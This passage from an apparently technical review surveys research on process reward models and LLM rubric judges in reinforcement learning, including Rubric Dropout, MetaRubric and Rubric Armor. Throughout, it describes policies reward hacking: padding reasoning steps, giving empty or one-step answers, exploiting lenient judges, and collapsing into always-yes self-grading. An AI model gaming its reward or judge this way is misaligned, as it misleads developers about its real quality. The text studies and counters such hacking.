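The sum makes the thinking steps more likely even though the answer is wrong, and makes every attempt to solve the problem less likely. A policy can raise this reward by thinking and never solving anything, which Cheng and colleagues observed. They instead set a solution's value to its lowest step score, which applies the minimum rule from the section on combining scores over time. Every step up to the weakest one gets that score as its credit, and later steps get 0. This also keeps the credit within the range of a single score, however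 long the solution is.

To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum. They multiply each score *r* by a weight proportional to exp(−*r*/*T*), with weights that sum to 1, and add up the results as before. The temperature *T* determines how close the sum is to the true minimum. At *T* = 1, which they use to illustrate the method, the first step in the example gets a credit of −0.14. Nine more thinking steps with a score of 1 would raise that to +0.18, so padding would still be rewarded. At *T* = 0.1, the credit would be −0.66 with or without the extra steps.

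The experiments used three Qwen2.5 models and a process reward model trained on PRM800K, a dataset of solutions to mathematics problems in which people marked the correctness of each step. Training with summed scores collapsed almost immediately. With the weakest-step rule, the models took 30% as many training steps to reach about the same accuracy as with a reward for correct final answers. The best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with a combination of step scores and 10% verifiable rewards, which come from checking final answers, and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

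Using the minimum step score favours short solutions, including ones that leave out useful checks, because an extra step can never raise the minimum but may lower it. If each step independently has a 5% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution has a 60% chance of having no low scores, and a twenty-step solution has only a 36% chance. Cheng and colleagues saw reward hacking in the form of answers with one step and answers with none, and they changed the baseline to guard against the one-step kind.

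Checking the final answer didn't prevent every collapse either. Some long, highly repetitive solutions passed the check, and training on them destroyed the policy within five updates.

### Paying for a better chance of success

*Rewarding Progress* (2024) instead scores a step by how much it changes the chance that a second policy, the prover, will eventually reach a correct answer. Suppose the prover would solve a problem 20% of the time from the start and 50% of the time after a good first step. That step scores +0.3. Repeating it in other words leaves the chance at 50% and scores 0. A mistake that lowers the chance to 30% scores −0.2, a correction that restores it to 50% scores +0.2, and a correct final answer raises it to 100% and scores +0.5. The policy therefore gains nothing by repeating a step or by making a mistake in order to fix it.

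These scores are undiscounted differences in potential, so they add up to the final chance of being correct minus the initial chance, here 0.8. They break Grześ's rule that the final potential must be zero, but this does no harm if the chances are exact. A complete answer's chance of being correct is either 1 or 0, so the scores add a second copy of the pass/fail reward and subtract a constant.

*Rewarding Progress* argues that the prover should differ from the policy being trained. A policy that never solves a problem has a 0% chance of success before and after every step, so its progress is always zero. A prover that can solve the problem from any starting point gives no signal either, because its chance stays at 100%. A useful prover succeeds noticeably more often after good steps than after bad ones.

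Summing the changes would leave the average policy-gradient update pointing in the same direction as with a pass/fail reward, by the baseline argument above. To change what the policy learns, a method can credit each step only with its own change. That can help a policy that rarely succeeds, but it loses the theorem's guarantee. A step might earn credit for setting up an argument that the prover can finish but the policy cannot.

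*Rewarding Progress* trained models to predict these changes and used them to guide a search through possible solutions. The search was over 8% more accurate than one guided by a model that scores only complete answers, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. Search exploits a score's errors less than training does, because the policy doesn't adapt to them. During training, if the predictor gives a wrong final answer a 90% chance of being correct, the policy receives almost the full reward for it, and the telescoping sum doesn't correct the error.

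## When a language model awards the partial credit

A language model that grades answers against a rubric can be wrong, just as a predictor of progress can, and the rubric can be incomplete. If a rubric for the hotel request has the criterion "states the price and the cancellation terms", and the model marks it as met by an answer that gives only the price, the model has made an error. If no criterion requires the hotel to have a free room on 3 May, the model can apply every criterion correctly and still give full marks to an answer that recommends a hotel with no room that day.

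The two failures need different remedies, so it helps to measure them separately. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) could do this in *Soft-SVeRL* because their prompts had requirements that a simple program can check, such as a word limit. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Command R7B with GRPO for 200 steps, using the share of checklist items that a judge marked as met as the reward. The table shows results on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with such requirements.

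| Checklist | Judge | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 73.9% |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-20B | 82.4% |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-OSS-120B | 84.0% |
| True requirements | GPT-OSS-20B | 85.9% |
| True requirements | GPT-OSS-120B | 86.6% |
| True requirements | Checking program | 87.2% |

With the larger judge, replacing the generated checklist with the true requirements gained 2.6 points, and replacing the judge with the program gained another 0.6. The checklist's errors therefore lost more points than the judge's. A poor judge can still prevent any improvement, as happened when the untrained model served as a fixed judge. Requirements like word limits are also much easier to check than medical advice.

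### What a lenient judge teaches

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* looks for both failures on open-ended questions. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both judges with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training. On Qwen's answers before GRPO training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

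Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of new credits that were wrong (by rubric weight) rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

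This share can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more. Once a policy stops improving, few real gains are left to credit, so the judge's random errors make up more of the new credit. Scores over time are better evidence of exploitation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The same policy's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper's text says a quarter. With the strong judge, the score peaked at 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

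In medical runs with the weak judge, larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned better scores from the panel, but the share of new credits that were wrong rose by about 25 percentage points for them too.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort all 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer didn't state. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right general topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Both judges had instructions to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing.

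### A better judge with the same rubric

With the strong judge, the training reward stayed close to the panel's score, but the policy still got worse in ways that the rubric didn't cover. The panel's three models compared pairs of medical answers, one from the untrained model and one from the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

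| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is how the rubrics are weighted. About 90% of the weight is on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and under 9% is on criteria that reward it for being correct or for leaving something out. During training, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers became almost three times as long. Those that met more criteria of the first kind also contained more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them, so the extra errors seem to come mostly from making more claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and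 colleagues did not test a rubric with different weights.

A stronger judge reduced the damage. In ratings made without a rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 points after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The size of the reversal depends partly on the judging instructions. The researchers told the models judging without a rubric to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which favours the untrained model's short answers. The reversal was weaker on HealthBench's prompts, where the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

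The panel can be wrong too. On a separate set of answers that medical experts had labelled, the strong training judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did (80.2 against 79.7 to 80.9, where 100 is full agreement). Some of the credits counted as the strong judge's errors may therefore be errors by the panel. The weak judge scored 76.3, only about four points lower, yet training against it went far worse. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is evidently a poor guide to how accurate it remains when a policy trains against it.

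### Warning signs and their limits

Grading every checkpoint with three expensive models is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a cheaper warning sign. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and compared how probable those answers were under the policy with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and reached its best value within 100 steps of when the panel's score did. A designer could use it to decide when to stop training, but the weak judge's reward did not show when to stop.

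No warning sign of this kind can be guaranteed to work. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for pass/fail rewards from a judge that never rejects a correct answer. Their argument compares two worlds in which the judge accepts the same answers, but all of those answers are correct in one world and some are wrong in the other. Training produces the same rewards, probabilities and updates in both, so no monitor based only on these can tell the worlds apart. For the same reason, no rule based on the training record alone can be guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without also reducing correct ones.

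The proof doesn't rule out signs that work in practice, but someone has to test them against outside information. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted answers for correctness and using the results to correct the updates. This reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers, both in simple one-step decision problems and with a language model.

### Hiding some of the criteria at each step

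Another approach makes the judge's errors harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that a policy can learn to exploit a fixed rubric. Many rubrics share general criteria such as "well-organized", so a policy that finds one layout the judge scores highly can earn that credit on every prompt whose rubric includes the criterion.

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, this judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to prompts from benchmarks not used in training. The stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much, too much to grade every training answer. They tracked the gap between the two judges' scores and the share of overclaimed criteria, meaning those that the training judge accepted but the stronger judge rejected.

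The two measures are closely related. At step 600 of the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the training judge accepted 87.7% of the criteria and the stronger judge accepted 48.7%. Only the training judge accepted 41.5% of the criteria (the overclaimed share), and only the stronger judge accepted 2.5%. The difference between these shares is the 39.0-point gap, and nearly all of the disagreement came from the training judge being more lenient.

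In that run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Yang and colleagues stress that the stronger judge is not ground truth, so they draw no conclusions from the size of the gap. Scoring every answer ten points too low would lower the stronger judge's whole curve without causing a decline, but errors that depend on the kind of answer could cause one, for instance if the judge underrated the long, formulaic answers that appear late in training.

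Rubric Dropout removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It uses the same remaining criteria for all answers to a prompt, since otherwise an answer could score higher than the others just because its criteria were easier. The method needs no extra calls to the judge, and evaluation uses the full rubric.

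Dropout could help because it weakens tricks that satisfy a single criterion more than it weakens broad improvements. Suppose half of the answers in a group beat the other half on one criterion, and dropout hides each criterion half the time. GRPO then gives advantages of +1 and −1 when the criterion is visible and 0 when it is hidden, so their average size is halved. If the better answers win on four criteria, at least one is visible 94% of the time. GRPO removes the scale of the rewards, so the advantages are again +1 and −1 in those cases, and their average size falls by only 6%. Yang and colleagues make a related argument about noise in the updates, which they describe as an intuition and not an established mechanism.

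The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Model | Subject | No dropout | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

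Dropout also lowered the overclaimed share in every row. The gains in science, up to 7 points, look fairly solid, but those in medicine may be chance, since nearly every figure comes from a single run. The researchers repeated only two runs, the 4B medical run with 50% of the criteria hidden and its Block Dropout counterpart (described below). The repeat of the first scored 23.1, which eliminates the 3-point gain. Their finding that hiding 60% of the criteria does harm may also be chance, because that run scored only half a point below the one without dropout.

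Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With half of the criteria hidden, the 8B model's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak of 67.5 would have beaten both, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover much the same thing and dropout hides each one half the time, it hides both only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout at the same rate. The largest gain was again for the 4B model in medicine, but in an earlier pair of runs there, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

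### A policy that judges its own answers

A designer may have no better judge than the policy itself. When the same parameters write and judge the answers, training can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient, whereas with a separate judge it can do so only by changing the answers. Dash and colleagues trained a model to judge itself without any protection against this, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while its measured reward improved. They call this always-yes collapse.

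Soft-SVeRL gives a reward of 1 if an answer passes every checklist item. Otherwise, the reward is the fraction of items passed, scaled down. Three safeguards are meant to keep the model's judgements of its own answers reliable.

- The model judges each item several times, and the item passes only if at least 75% of the votes are yes.
- The model also trains as a judge. It practises on answers with known labels and on its own recent answers, which it labels "met" if at least 75% of its votes were yes and "not met" if at most 37.5% were.
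- A penalty discourages yes votes on answers that failed at least one item.

Only the known labels add information from outside the model. The model's own votes can reduce random errors, but they repeat any mistake it makes consistently. The penalty can also teach the model to doubt correct verdicts, because an answer that fails one item may still meet the others. Reducing the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the IFEval score from 74.8% to 75.6%. Adding the model's own recent answers raised it to 76.3%, and increasing the votes from three to eight raised it to 77.0%.

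The best self-judging version gained 3.1 points over the untrained model, compared with 11.1 points when a separate GPT-OSS-120B model was the judge. The comparison is uneven because the self-judging runs lasted 100 steps and the others 500. The unprotected model collapsed over 400 steps, so the shorter runs also don't show that the safeguards would work for that long.

### Revising the rubric during training

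In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested how much a judge's credit depends on what an answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general remarks and left the required content in place, they credited 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric gives credit for asking where the patient lives. The answer only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still credits it.

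MetaRubric changes both the judging and the rubric. The judge gives each criterion three scores from 0 to 1, for whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. A small language model also tries to answer quiz questions using only the policy's response, and the policy earns extra reward when the small model succeeds.

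After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails. It can also reword an ambiguous criterion, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The new wording must bring verdicts on held-out answers closer to those of a reference panel, and a separate review must confirm that the requirement is unchanged. Without these checks, the rubric could drift towards what the policy already does.

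PubMedQA is a set of biomedical research questions with known answers, so a model's responses can be scored without a judge. The table shows accuracy after training with the static rubric under two algorithms, and with MetaRubric.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 70.0% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 48.0% | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

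MetaRubric beat GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points. But Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation, achieved most of that gain without changing the rubric. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench-Hard, Dr. GRPO did slightly better with Qwen3-4B, scoring 13.3 against MetaRubric's 13.0, though every figure here comes from a single run.

The revised rubric can also do worse than the original when it is used from the start of training. When Fan and Yoon retrained Qwen3-4B with only the final version, the model scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, below the 10.6 that GRPO reached with the original rubric. They suggest that the sequence of revisions matters, because criteria that suit the policy's late mistakes may be less useful early on. A team that wants to reuse a revised rubric for another model should therefore test it first.

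### Repairing the rubric before training

A designer can also look for gaps in a rubric before the policy exploits them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alternates between attacking the rubric and repairing it. In the attack, a language model tries to write an answer that earns full marks despite a serious defect. In the paper's example, the rubric only requires the answer to name the capital of France, and the model's answer names Paris but places it in Asia. The attack succeeds if the judge gives the answer full marks and a second model confirms that the defect is real and serious.

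Another model then revises the rubric. The method keeps the revision if the faulty answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. It stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

The main test used pairs of answers from nine evaluation sets and counted how often a rubric gave the better answer the higher score. Rubrics written directly by a language model did so in 70.1% of cases, the best competing method in 74.0% and RubricArmor in 77.1%. Both parts of RubricArmor's attack contributed, since accuracy fell to 72.8% when the method wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric, and to 71.7% when it looked for exploits without writing answers. The researchers also report that RubricArmor had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after reinforcement learning, across three policy models.

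A repaired rubric can still give a faulty answer a high reward. The method accepts a repair once the faulty answer fails one criterion, so with ten equally weighted criteria, that answer still earns 0.9, and a policy can make up the loss elsewhere. A criterion about the location of Paris also won't detect a different false claim. The attacker looks for exploits only before training, while the policy keeps searching throughout. The method therefore works best for weaknesses that another language model can foresee.

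### Yes/no verdicts or scores on a scale

Most of these methods ask the judge for a yes or no on each criterion, but a half-met criterion can still get partial credit on average. If a judge accepts half-met criteria 40% of the time, their average score is 0.4, the same as on a scale that always gives them 0.4. The yes/no verdict adds noise but makes errors easier to count. The shares of wrong credits and overclaimed criteria both come from comparing one judge's verdicts with another's. On a scale, a researcher would first have to decide whether a 0.6 from one judge and a 0.4 from the other counts as an error.

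The errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found point to a weakness of yes/no verdicts. In more than a third of the cases where credit was wrongly given, the answer met only part of a criterion but received its full weight. A scale could have awarded half the weight, but so could splitting the criterion into two yes/no questions.

Dash and colleagues compared a yes/no verdict on each item with a single yes/no verdict on the whole answer. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, separate verdicts led to an IFEval score of 84.2%, against 80.8% for the single verdict. With GPT-OSS-120B, the single verdict did slightly better, at 85.6% against 85.0%. The smaller judge recognised 87% of the items that an answer met but only 48% of the answers that met every requirement. It also wrongly accepted 28% of unmet items, a consistent bias that averaging does not remove.

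The evidence for scales is just as indirect. *MetaRubric* scores satisfaction on a scale, and removing its checks for content and evidence lowered the HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points. The version without those checks still used a scale, so the comparison supports only the checks. In the earlier experiments, a single overall score from 1 to 10 did better than a weighted sum of yes/no verdicts, and a four-point scale mostly did better than an eleven-point one. Each of these comparisons also changed something else. A clean test would keep the rubric, the judge and the policy the same, change only the form of the verdict, and have a separate panel grade the results.

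Until such a test settles the matter, the choice between yes/no and graded scoring can depend on the criterion. A yes/no verdict suits a criterion such as whether an answer names a drug's maximum dose, because a second judge can check the verdict against the text. Conciseness is a matter of degree, so a yes/no verdict on it depends on a cut-off that only the judge knows.
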